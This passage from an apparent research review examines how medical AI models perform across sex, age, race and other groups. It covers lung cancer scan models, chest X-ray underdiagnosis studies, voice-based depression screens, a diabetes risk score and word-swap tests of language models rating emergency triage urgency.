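| 61 and under, over 61 | Venkadesh21 | 0.90, 0.88 | 65%, 70% | 8%, 12% |
| 61 and under, over 61 | PanCan2b | 0.81, 0.76 | 37%, 40% | 7%, 12% |

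Differences in performance between women and men vary by model. Venkadesh21 has the same AUC for both sexes and similar error rates. Sybil has a lower AUC for men (p < 0.001) and detects a larger share of malignant scans in women at the same false positive rate. PanCan2b has a similar AUC for both sexes but produces more true positives and more false positives in women, because its formula multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by about 1.8 for women, all else being equal.

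The largest gap in the table involves the smallest group, Black participants, who contributed only 188 scans, 28 of them malignant. Venkadesh21 flagged 11 of the 28 (95% interval for sensitivity, 21% to 59%), Sybil flagged 12 and PanCan2b flagged 10. Gaur and colleagues report a racial disparity only for Venkadesh21, but it differs from the other two models mainly in having higher sensitivity in White participants.

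The gap of 30 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it in a single comparison of this size. However, Gaur and colleagues made 126 comparisons, covering sensitivity and specificity for seven characteristics, three models and three thresholds. They called a gap substantial if the two 95% intervals did not overlap, and this one met that criterion at only one of the three thresholds. The difference in AUC was not significant (p = 0.14).

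This finding is still worth taking seriously because Venkadesh21 flagged a smaller share of scans from Black participants than from White participants (about 12% vs 16%), even though cancer was more common in the Black participants' scans (15% vs 10%). A well-calibrated model should probably flag a larger share of scans from the group with more cancer.

All three models detected a larger share of the malignant scans in people over 61 but also raised more false alarms in that group, so they seem to give older people higher scores whether or not they have cancer. False alarms were much more frequent at the lower threshold, which gives 90% sensitivity overall. At that threshold, Sybil wrongly flagged 55% of the cancer-free scans in people over 61 and 43% in younger people. The figures were 61% and 49% for PanCan2b, and 36% and 30% for Venkadesh21.

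### From "unexplained" to "unfair"

Gaur and colleagues used JustEFAB, an ethical framework for medical machine learning, to judge which of these gaps were unfair. Under this framework, a gap is an "ethically significant bias" if it systematically worsens a group's treatment because of the group's identity rather than clinical need.

To check whether the gaps came from group membership itself or from other differences between the groups, they looked for confounders, which are traits that are more common in one group and could explain the gap. For each gap, they took the ten recorded traits whose frequency differed most between the two groups. They split the scans by one trait at a time and compared the groups separately among people with and without it. If the gap persisted in either subset, they ruled out that trait as the explanation.

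34% of the men and 13% of the women had worked without a mask in jobs hazardous to the lungs. Among these people, Sybil's AUC was 0.79 for both sexes. Among everyone else, it was 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men, so Gaur and colleagues concluded that such work did not explain the gap between the sexes.

Height was the only trait that came close to explaining Sybil's lower AUC in men. When the study compared tall men with tall women and shorter men with shorter women, the AUC gap shrank from 0.07 to about 0.04 in each comparison and was no longer significant. Only ten malignant scans came from tall women, however, so the comparison between tall men and women provides little evidence. The study rejected height as a confounder because it has no strong link to lung cancer risk. With no other explanation left, it judged Sybil's lower performance in men unfair.

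The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The men in the trial had smoked more, had more often done hazardous work and were taller, and testing such traits one at a time can't show their combined effect. A trait can also make cancers harder to recognise without making them more common, so height can't be ruled out just because it is weakly linked to cancer risk.

A more basic problem is that the reference standard doesn't match Sybil's score. The score estimates the risk of cancer within a year, but a scan counted as malignant even if the participant was diagnosed more than a year later. If men were more often diagnosed years after the scan, Sybil would look worse in men even if its one-year predictions were equally good for both sexes. The ten traits did not include the time from scan to diagnosis.

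Earlier tests of Sybil also suggest that it has no general bias against men. Gaur and colleagues cite two studies that found no difference in AUC between the sexes, one on a different set of scans from the same trial and one on screening data from two American hospitals. They take the disagreement with their own results as a sign that a model can have different biases in different populations. The disagreement could equally come from how they selected their scans, which were all from a dataset of people with visible nodules.

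The check is even weaker for the racial gap. High blood pressure was more common in Black participants, so Gaur and colleagues split the scans by that diagnosis. Among Black participants, Venkadesh21 detected 3 of the 16 malignant scans from those with high blood pressure and 8 of the 12 (67%) from those without it, close to its 71% sensitivity in White participants without it. Under their rule, the large racial gap among participants with high blood pressure was enough to rule out blood pressure as a confounder. But groups of 16 and 12 scans can easily differ this much by chance, and they are too small to show whether anything explains the gap. Gaur and colleagues suggest that the model's training data included too few Black participants. That is plausible, although Sybil did better in women, who contributed only 41% of its training scans.

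Gaur and colleagues skipped this check for age because age is an established risk factor for lung cancer. That may justify higher scores for older people, if the scores match their actual risk. But the additional false alarms still do harm, because some of the people who get them will have unnecessary scans or biopsies. Gaur and colleagues themselves accept that explaining a gap doesn't always justify it, since they say that a gap explained by unequal access to screening would still be unfair.

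### The underdiagnosis dispute of 2021 and 2022

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a standard neural network on three public collections of X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Together they contain 707,626 images from 129,819 patients.

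The researchers focused on the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. They counted an underdiagnosis whenever the model gave this label to an X-ray with disease, so the underdiagnosis rate is 100% minus the sensitivity for detecting at least one of the listed diseases. They used one threshold for everyone, chosen to maximise the F1 score, a kind of average of sensitivity and positive predictive value.

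In the Boston data, the model more often underdiagnosed patients who were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Rates were often even higher in patients with two of these characteristics. For example, they were higher in Hispanic women than in white women. The Stanford data also showed more underdiagnosis in women and younger patients. In the NIH data, the rates were instead highest in men and in patients over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying, and the group over 80 was very small.

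Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, in which the model reports disease in someone who has none. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that a merely noisy model would make more errors of both kinds in the groups it served badly. They concluded that the model was selectively labelling under-served patients as healthy and might be amplifying an existing bias in medical care. But a score shift, as in the hypothetical groups A and B earlier, also moves the two error rates in opposite directions, so the model could have recognised disease equally well in every group.

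*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), one of two critical comments published in *Nature Medicine* that year, argued that a single threshold should be expected to produce gaps in underdiagnosis when groups differ in age and in how common disease is. Depending on race, 7% to 9% of women over 40 in the Stanford data had the label "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model that can detect signs of age in an X-ray will learn to score young women as more likely to be healthy, and will then miss more of those who are ill.

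Their second objection was that the reference labels could be wrong. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and when its developers compared its labels with radiologists' own, its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76 out of a perfect 1. The reports could also be wrong more often for some groups. Because the researchers had split each dataset at random, the test labels would contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Testing could therefore miss bias that a model had learned from the doctors, or find bias in a fair model.

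This warning is sound, but it doesn't readily explain the 2021 result. Suppose that 100 Black patients are ill and doctors have wrongly recorded "no finding" for 20 of them. A perfect model would report disease in all 100, so it would appear to make no underdiagnoses and 20 overdiagnoses when checked against the records. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite pattern in under-served groups, with more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis. Faulty labels could still have trained the model to miss disease in these groups, but then the concern about bias would be justified.

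In the other comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that researchers must rule out confounding before attributing a difference to group membership. According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied that they agreed with several points, including those about prevalence, biased training data and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinics use such models.

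The pattern has since appeared in a newer kind of model that learns from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, reports underdiagnosis rates in the Boston data that differ by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis. But rates at a single threshold can't show whether a model is worse at ranking some groups' X-rays or only gives them higher or lower scores overall.

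### Ranking and error rates in 133 models

Lotfinia and colleagues addressed that question in 2026 with 133 models and 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Each model combines an encoder, a large pretrained neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers, with a simple classifier that uses those numbers to score the image for one condition. The researchers trained only the classifiers. They trained one for each pairing of nine encoders and 13 chest findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, which gave 117 chest X-ray models. Of the other 16 models, eight detect skin cancer and eight detect glaucoma, an eye disease.

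Each model has one threshold for all groups and hospitals. The researchers set it on separate validation images so that the model would flag 80% of the images that showed the finding. They measured each gap as the highest group value minus the lowest, and tested it by resampling whole patients.

When patients from all hospitals were pooled, the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups in all 117 chest models, with a median gap of 21 points, and the AUC differed significantly in 40 of them. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and 77% of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so the pooled comparison of racial groups is partly a comparison of two hospitals. Within each hospital, the gaps in AUC were no longer significant.

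| Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray models | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUC gap (gap expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant false positive rate gap | 107 | 54 |
| Median false positive rate gap (gap expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |

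In the typical Boston model, the group with the most false alarms had about 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the fewest. At Stanford, the difference was about 6. The models counted here are not independent replications, because they all share the same patients and many share an encoder.

In Boston, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, when about 29 would be expected if the two were unrelated. Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 models, and White patients had the highest in 75. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% and the median sensitivity 50% for Hispanic patients, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. If the scores follow normal curves of equal spread, each group's figures imply an AUC of about 0.78, which is the pattern expected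 if Hispanic patients' scores are shifted lower than White patients' scores.

The Stanford evidence for a shift is weaker. The same group had both of the lowest rates in 48 models, compared with an expected 39, and that group was usually Black patients.

Racial groups can also differ in age and in how their X-rays were taken. Very sick patients are often X-rayed lying in bed, with the beam passing from front to back. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients from the same hospital and age band with the same type of view, the gap in false positive rates was still significant in 88 of the 117 models.

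False positive rates differed significantly by sex in most of the models in Boston and at a Spanish hospital, in about half of them at Stanford, and in none of those tested on the NIH data. The AUC differed significantly by sex only at the Spanish hospital, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of these eight detect an enlarged heart, and their AUC is slightly higher for women than for men.

### Age, insurance, skin and eyes

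Comparisons within hospitals found significant differences between age groups in AUC for 64 of the 117 chest models and in false positive rate for 116. The AUC differences mean that many of the models are worse at distinguishing disease from health at some ages, and using a separate threshold for each age group would not fix this.

Most of the gaps in performance between patients with different insurance were probably due to age. Within hospitals, 59 models had significant gaps in AUC by insurance, and 116 had significant gaps in false positive rates. But people aged 60 or over account for 81% of the X-rays of patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65, and 28% of those of patients with Medicaid. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band, no model had a significant gap in AUC, and only 18 had one in false positive rates.

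The skin and eye models had no significant AUC gap for any characteristic, and no significant gap in sensitivity or false positive rate by skin type, race or ethnicity. But all 16 models had significant age gaps in both rates. The median age gap in false positive rate was 32 points for the skin models and 42 points for the glaucoma models.

The findings on race and skin type are much less reassuring than they seem because the groups were small. The glaucoma test set had 422 Black, 244 Asian and 104 Hispanic patients, and only 689 skin images showed either of the two darkest skin types. Even without a correction for multiple testing, an AUC gap typically had to exceed about 0.07 by skin type, 0.08 by race and 0.10 by ethnicity to be statistically significant.

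### Race-balanced pretraining

A common suggestion is that gaps come from encoders trained mostly on White patients. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this with another 299 chest models. They trained 22 encoders themselves on the Boston X-rays, some on the hospital's natural mix of patients and others on a balanced set of 5,576 images from each of five racial categories. They also used an untrained encoder with random settings.

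None of the 299 models had a significant race gap in AUC within either hospital. The gaps in false positive rates varied little between encoders. Averaged over the two hospitals, the median gap was 9.6 percentage points with the balanced encoders, 8.9 with the unbalanced ones and 9.3 with the random one. For encoders trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, removing words about race, sex and age from the reports made no significant difference either.

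The random encoder's result is the most informative because it means that the gap can arise without any pretraining. Balanced data may still help, since the researchers balanced only the data for the encoders and trained every final classifier on the ordinary mix of patients. They did not test a model trained on balanced data throughout.

### How large an AUC gap the tests could miss

The contrast between 107 models and none makes the two measures look more different than they are. Few X-rays have any given finding, so the test could detect a modest gap in false positive rates but only a large gap in AUC.

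In Boston, an AUC gap had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant before correction for multiple testing. A gap of that size is large enough that, if scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model with an AUC of 0.856 in one group and 0.776 in another would find 59% of cases in the first group and 42% in the second at a false positive rate of 10%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also measured how often their test detects a real gap. They shuffled the race labels among the patients of both hospitals, then added random noise to the smallest group's scores to lower its AUC. The test detected the gap only 25% of the time when the noise produced a typical AUC gap of 0.04, and 64% of the time when the gap was 0.08. Tests within a single hospital would probably miss more gaps because they include fewer patients.

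The sizes of the gaps are better evidence than the counts. In Boston, the median gap in false positive rates was about three times as large as expected by chance, and at Stanford it was about twice as large. The median AUC gap was no larger than expected by chance at Stanford and only slightly larger in Boston. Score shifts therefore seem to be the main source of the racial gaps in error rates, but in Boston there may also be a smaller, real difference in how well the models rank patients.

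The researchers looked for the same contrast in nine published studies. Of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were statistically significant, compared with at most 1 of 34 gaps in AUC. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 20 of the 34 AUC gaps come from a single study of pancreatic cancer. The skin cancer model DeepDerm had a non-significant AUC gap of 0.11 between lighter and darker skin, while its sensitivity differed by 46 points. An AUC gap of 0.11 would matter a great deal if it were real, but the test set was too small to tell.

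### Does the underdiagnosis finding stand?

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosis rates in the Boston data differed by 12.2 percentage points between groups defined by race and sex together. Chance does not explain this gap, because Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that it would produce a difference of only about 3.6 points in groups of that size, after allowing for repeated images of the same patient. Of the 117 newer Boston models, 61 had their lowest sensitivity for Hispanic patients.

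The later results suggest that, within a hospital, such models mostly rank X-rays about equally well across race and sex, and that the shared threshold gives each group a different balance of missed disease and false alarms. This changes the interpretation of the 2021 finding that the two error rates moved in opposite directions, which had looked like evidence that the model was failing under-served patients in particular. A hospital that finds a gap in error rates between groups should therefore examine its threshold before it pays for a new model, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether separate thresholds would work. For younger and older patients, the threshold is only part of the problem.

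Missing a patient's disease is just as harmful when the model's threshold is the cause. If a hospital used one of these models to decide whose X-ray a doctor sees first, sick patients in the group with lower scores would wait longer, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues feared.

The 2026 study also does not resolve the objection about labels. Its labels for American chest X-rays come from the same two hospitals' reports. If radiologists there overlooked disease more often in Black patients, a model trained on those labels could repeat their errors and still have the same AUC in every racial group. Bernhardt and colleagues thought the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, was for experts to relabel the images.

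## How do mental-health and disease-risk screens based on speech, records and text perform across groups?

Researchers usually test depression screening software against a questionnaire that the speaker has filled in, because there is no image for an expert to re-examine, as there is when the label on a chest X-ray is in doubt. If men and women, or older and younger people, answer the questionnaire differently, part of the measured gap in accuracy between them will come from their answers.

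### From a voice recording to a flag

The usual questionnaire is the PHQ-8, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of eight symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as depression. The PHQ-9 adds a question about thoughts of suicide or self-harm and has the same cut-off. The review *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* lists ten studies. Nine used one of these two questionnaires, and only four tested their model on outside data.

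Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested a typical commercial depression screen, made by Kintsugi. Three of the five authors work for Kintsugi and hold equity in it. The researchers recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media, who completed the PHQ-9 and then answered the question "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds. The software reduces the sound of each recording to 1,024 numbers, which a small neural network turns into a score between 0 and 1. A score above about 0.56 means that the tool detected signs of depression, and a score below about 0.44 means that it didn't. For scores in between, which about a fifth of the people in the test set received, the tool gives no answer and recommends further evaluation.

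Kintsugi's tool analyses the sound of speech and ignores the words. Acoustic signs of depression include quieter, slower speech, longer pauses and a monotonous pitch. Other tools transcribe the speech and look for signs such as negative sentiment, few positive words and frequent use of "I".

Pitch also depends heavily on a speaker's sex, because men's and women's vocal folds differ in size. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, ranked 88 acoustic features by how well they separated depressed speakers from others. The top five were all among the 20 features that best separated women from men. A model trained on such features can easily learn to associate a low voice with good mental health.

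### What the questionnaire does to the result

The PHQ-9 is itself a screening test. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found it about 85% sensitive and 85% specific compared with a diagnostic interview. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, about 85 of them will score 10 or more, and so will about 135 of the 900 who are not.

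Judging a screening tool against a questionnaire distorts the comparison between groups when one group answers less accurately. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men are depressed, but 100 of the 300 play down their symptoms and score below 10, the cutoff for depression. A tool that flags 75% of depressed men and 25% of other men, regardless of their answers, will flag 150 of the 200 men classed as depressed. It will also flag 250 of the 800 classed as healthy, which gives an apparent false positive rate of 31%. If women all answer candidly, the same tool will have a false positive rate of 25% among them, so it will look worse for men even though it works equally well for both.

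Now suppose a second tool has learned from the questionnaires not to flag the 100 reticent men. It finds only half of the men who are depressed, but it looks better than the first tool because its apparent sensitivity for men is still 75% and its apparent false positive rate for them falls to 22%.

Wiley and colleagues (some of whom work for the companies Quome and TELL) found that whether a tool appears to work can depend on the questionnaire it is tested against. They ran a later, open-source Kintsugi model on recordings of 136 pregnant women who had each completed two questionnaires. The AUC was 0.510, no better than guessing, against the PHQ-8 and 0.645 against a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale.

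The PHQ-8 includes questions about sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy changes even in women who aren't depressed, whereas the Edinburgh scale is mostly about feelings. Wiley and colleagues suggest that the model detects distress and that the physical items obscure it. The evidence is fairly weak, because they hadn't planned the comparison and the 95% interval for the difference of 0.135 runs from 0.019 to 0.248. But the same problem could arise with older people, who often sleep badly or feel tired because of other illnesses. A tool could then agree less well with the PHQ-8 in older people without being any worse at detecting their depression.

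In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) tried to check the PHQ-8 questionnaire against therapists' judgement. They picked 42 phone calls for which the software's estimate and the PHQ-8 score differed by at least two grades of severity, and asked therapists who knew neither result to listen. The therapists agreed with the software twice as often as with the questionnaire. However, the therapists and the software judged the same conversation, which makes them more likely to agree. The published results also don't divide the 42 calls by age or sex, so we can't tell from them whether some groups misreport more than others.

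### Women and men

Kintsugi's tool has the clearest gap between the sexes. The table leaves out the people for whom it gave no answer.

| Group | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% (71.4–76.5) | 68.9% (66.2–71.4) |
| Men | 59.3% (54.0–64.4) | 83.9% (80.8–86.7) |
| Under 60 | 71.9% (69.5–74.2) | 71.8% (69.6–73.9) |
| 60 and over | 63.4% (54.3–71.9) | 86.8% (81.6–91.0) |
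| White | 70.7% (67.7–73.5) | 72.8% (70.0–75.4) |
| Black | 72.4% (64.0–79.8) | 75.9% (69.3–81.7) |
| Hispanic | 80.3% (72.6–86.6) | 68.6% (60.1–76.3) |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% (60.7–73.7) | 77.5% (72.8–81.8) |

The tool misses about 41 of every 100 men who score 10 or more, compared with 26 of every 100 women. It also raises about half as many false alarms in men. If the scores follow normal curves of equal spread, these figures imply an AUC of about 0.79 for women and 0.81 for men. Both values are somewhat too high, because leaving out the doubtful cases makes any tool look better. This should affect the sexes about equally, since *Mazur Supplemental Materials* reports that women and men were about equally likely to get no answer.

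The gap therefore appears to come from men receiving lower scores overall. Mazur and colleagues suggest that, because fewer men than women have depression, an algorithm may learn to associate a masculine voice with lower risk, which would lower men's scores. They also note that men made up only 27% of the training data. That may have contributed, but a shortage of data would more likely make the tool worse at ranking men, and the figures don't show this.

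A British tool has a similar gap for anxiety. *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 30,135 people reading a passage aloud and talking about their recent mood. Five of the six authors work for thymia, which developed the model. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. It estimates 15 symptoms from the sound, timing and words of the recordings, then uses those symptoms to estimate the probability of depression and of anxiety.

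Most of the 30,135 people supplied data for building the model. The comparison between groups covers 1,489 people for depression and 1,477 for anxiety, and the reference standard is again the speakers' self-reports.

| Groups compared | Depression: AUC | Depression: largest gap in error rates | Anxiety: AUC | Anxiety: largest gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 0.838, 0.828 | 11 points | 0.825, 0.800 | 25 points |
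| Under 35, 35 and over | 0.826, 0.848 | 10 points | 0.814, 0.836 | 5 points |
| White, all others | 0.850, 0.840 | 2 points | 0.843, 0.814 | 6 points |
| British accent, all others | 0.835, 0.846 | 9 points | 0.821, 0.831 | 17 points |

The 25-point gap arose mainly because the model identified a larger share of women with anxiety than of men with anxiety. About 30% of the people in the test set had anxiety, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Yet the AUCs for women and men differ by only 0.025. Norbury and colleagues suspect that the model learned from training data in which anxiety was much more common in women. That would raise women's scores, so a threshold shared by both groups would identify more of the women with anxiety.

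Both companies' tools miss more men than women, and this seems to be due more to the threshold than to how the tools rank people. Men may also under-report their symptoms, in which case the tools could be missing even more men than measured.

### Age and social vulnerability

In the Kintsugi study, the tool had lower sensitivity and much higher specificity for speakers aged 60 and over than for younger ones. By the same rough calculation as before, it ranks older people at least as well as younger people but gives them lower scores. The sensitivity for older people has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

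Karlin and colleagues tested a tool that uses both sound and words on 2,007 recorded calls between members of an American health insurer and their case managers. Three of the seven authors are affiliated with Ellipsis Health, which makes the tool. The case managers had asked the PHQ questions during the calls, and the researchers removed those sections from the recordings. More than half of the callers scored 10 or more on the PHQ, so the group was much more depressed than the people a screening programme would test.

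Karlin and colleagues report the same AUC in the final test, 0.81, overall and for both sexes, all three age groups and all four levels of social vulnerability. Separate calculations would almost never agree like this, so these figures can't be used to compare the groups, although they conclude that the model performed consistently across all major subgroups.

A second measure in the same tables, the concordance correlation coefficient, does vary by age. It measures how closely the estimated PHQ-8 scores match the real ones, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the final test it was 0.53 for 462 women and 0.54 for 207 men. It was highest for people aged 65 and over, at 0.61, compared with 0.57 for those under 40 and 0.47 for those aged 40 to 64.

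The coefficient fell steadily from 0.61 in the least socially vulnerable areas to 0.44 in the most vulnerable, based on callers' postcodes. The 0.44 comes from only 51 people, and chance could explain the difference. However, the coefficient was also lowest in the most vulnerable areas, at 0.46, in the larger set of calls that the researchers used to refine the model. The pattern is therefore worth testing again with more people, and "consistent" seems too strong a description of the results so far.

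### Ethnicity

*Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (Lu, Harati and colleagues, 2020), a study from Ellipsis Health, reported results for two separate models, one based on sound and one on words. People spoke for four or five minutes about topics such as work and home life and then completed the PHQ-8.

| Group | Test sessions | AUC, sound | AUC, words |
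|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,080 | 0.779 | 0.825 |
| Caucasian | 2,039 | 0.796 | 0.826 |
| African American | 241 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 248 | 0.676 | 0.788 |
| Asian American | 185 | 0.789 | 0.841 |

The acoustic model's AUC was 0.10 lower for Hispanic speakers than overall, a statistically significant difference. The word-based model's gap was 0.04 and not significant. AUCs for women and men differed by no more than 0.005 on either model.

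Only about 62 of the 248 Hispanic sessions came from people with depression, so the AUC of 0.676 has a wide 95% interval, from roughly 0.59 to 0.76. Lu and colleagues also compared groups by age, smoking, marital status and American state, and with so many comparisons one or two would probably reach significance by chance. If the gap is real, a shortage of training data doesn't fully explain it. The training set had about as many African American sessions as Hispanic ones, and fewer Asian American ones, but the model's AUC was close to average for those two groups. Accent or bilingualism might be involved, since a model that uses only the words would be less affected by them.

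Later work hasn't settled whether the gap remains. Karlin and colleagues studied an Ellipsis tool five years later but had no data on race or ethnicity. Kintsugi's acoustic tool had its highest sensitivity in Hispanic speakers. Norbury and colleagues found only small differences by ethnicity, but they compared White speakers with about 400 people from all other groups combined, which would hide a problem specific to one group.

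Yang and colleagues, who have no commercial ties, trained a simple model to estimate anxiety during public speaking from four acoustic measures, using 229 recordings from 30 native English speakers. African American women rated their own anxiety at 41.6 on average, White women at 49.8 and Hispanic women at 54.7. The model's average estimates were 50.1, 50.0 and 51.8 respectively, so it overestimated the anxiety of African American women by more than 8 points and underestimated that of Hispanic women by about 3. The pattern was similar in men.

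A model that has learned little will give everyone a score near the average, so its errors will be largest for the groups furthest from the average. Yang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, and could have arisen even if the model processed African American voices no differently from others. With 30 speakers divided among six groups, one or two unusual people could also have produced these results.

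Small groups remain common in this field. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) compares its models across groups defined by both age and gender. The youngest group included only six women, and the authors warn that the differences may be due to poor statistics.

### Why a diabetes score ranks older people less well

Risk scores calculated from health records or surveys often rely heavily on age, which affects how well they perform within an age group. The diabetes model described earlier uses eight facts that need no blood test, including age, body mass index, physical activity and past heart attacks. Age contributed the most to its predictions. The model's AUC was 0.742 at ages 18 to 39, 0.728 at 40 to 59, and 0.607 at 60 and over.

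Age can't help a model separate people with diabetes from people without it when everyone is the same age. Suppose that, across all adults, age alone gives an AUC of 0.72 and a model's other inputs together give 0.65. If the two are independent and their scores are normally distributed, a model that uses both will have an AUC of about 0.76. Among seventy-year-olds, the same model will have an AUC of 0.65 because only the other inputs vary, even though it uses the same information in the same way for everyone. This effect may also explain part of the low AUC of the PREVENT heart-risk equation among people with public insurance, many of whom are over 65.

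This can't be the whole explanation for the diabetes result, because the younger age groups are restricted too. Diabetes may become much more common between 18 and 39 and then level off later in life, so age would help more to rank people in the younger group. A high body mass index or a past heart attack may also be a weaker predictor of diabetes in old age, when both are common in people without it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* treats the gap as severe bias, but its data can't separate these explanations from a fault in the model. Training a new model only on people over 60 would be a useful test. If its AUC was also about 0.61, the eight facts would contain too little information to predict diabetes well in older people.

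A low AUC still matters to the people affected. The researchers put the prevalence of diabetes in the elderly at 25 to 30% and found the model useful at risk thresholds of 10% to 18%. At such a threshold, the model would probably flag most people over 60, so offering all of them a blood test might work nearly as well.

The gap between men (0.723) and women (0.712) would make little difference to a patient. Its published p value of 0.142 is hard to reconcile with the confidence intervals, which are only 0.004 wide and don't overlap. With more than half a million people of each sex, a difference of 0.011 should be highly statistically significant.

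The study's data limit what we can conclude about screening. The survey asked people by telephone whether a doctor had told them they had diabetes, so people with undiagnosed diabetes, whom screening is meant to find, counted as healthy. The model uses race and ethnicity as an input, but the researchers couldn't report its accuracy by race because this information was missing for 44% of the survey.

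### Changing one word in a written case

Researchers can test a language model by changing only the word for race or sex in a written description of a patient and seeing whether the model's answer changes. This test isn't possible with a voice recording or an X-ray.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested models from five families, including Llama and Mistral, on Black and White versions of 120 real emergency cases from one American hospital. The models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Their ratings for the two versions of a case differed in 6 to 11% of comparisons. Some of these differences would occur because the models' answers vary randomly between runs, but random differences should go equally often in both directions. The Black version got the more urgent rating 462 times and the White version 112 times. All five models rated the Black version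 as more urgent more often than the White version.

The researchers also had teams of five copies of a model discuss each case and agree on a level. In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the teams treated the Black version as more urgent on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, which equals a net shift of one level in 2 to 7 of every 100 cases. The teams' final decisions showed no disparity by sex.

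Emergency departments see patients in order, so treating one patient as more urgent makes others wait longer. Wang and colleagues argue that it is harmful for care to depend on a patient's identity, whether that makes the care more or less urgent.

An ordinary accuracy check did not show the effect. In the 60 cases with a recorded urgency level, the average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.034 of a level in any model. Calculating an AUC for each group could also fail to show it, because AUC is unchanged by a shift that is the same for every patient in the group.

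Comparing AUC or sensitivity across racial groups means comparing different people, who may also differ in age, illness and other ways. A word-swap test compares each patient with an altered copy of the same patient, so those differences can't explain the result, and it needs no reference standard. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to ten models that assigned urgency levels to children. The researchers added one line to each case, on details such as the family's race, language or insurance, or how crowded the department was. One general-purpose model changed its answer 16% of the time, despite instructions to ignore such information. After the researchers trained it further on triage cases, it changed its answer 5% of the time. Some of the added lines, such as arrival by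 ambulance, may contain real clinical information, so not every change is a bias.

A model can also pass a word-swap test and still work badly for a group. Both versions of a case contain the same notes, so the test can't show whether the model misses serious illness more often in Black patients because their notes are shorter or describe their symptoms less fully. Changing or removing one word still leaves other clues to a patient's race, such as an address.

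## Where do the gaps come from?

A sensitivity of 60% in one group and 75% in another could mean that the model was trained on too few images from the first group, that patients in that group had milder disease, or that their hospital recorded diagnoses inaccurately. Each cause needs a different remedy. More training images, for example, won't correct a wrong diagnosis. The table shows the pattern each main cause would tend to produce in the affected group.

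| Cause | AUC within the group | Errors at a shared threshold | A sign that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training cases | Lower | More missed cases, more false alarms | The gap shrinks as the group's share of the training data grows |
| Lower prevalence, in a group the model can recognise | Unchanged | More missed cases, fewer false alarms | Scores match actual risk in each group |
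| Milder disease | Lower | More missed cases, same false alarms | The gap shrinks among patients with equally severe disease |
| Random errors in the reference standard | Looks lower | Both errors look more frequent | The gap changes when experts relabel the images |
| Disease never confirmed in untested patients | Can look unchanged or higher | Missed cases don't appear | Testing everyone reveals them |
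| Disease physically harder to see | Lower | More missed cases, more false alarms | Human readers struggle too |
| Different camera, scanner or view | Unchanged or lower | Either direction | The gap shrinks among images taken the same way |
| Shortcut based on group membership | Unchanged | Missed cases and false alarms move in opposite directions | The gap changes at another hospital |

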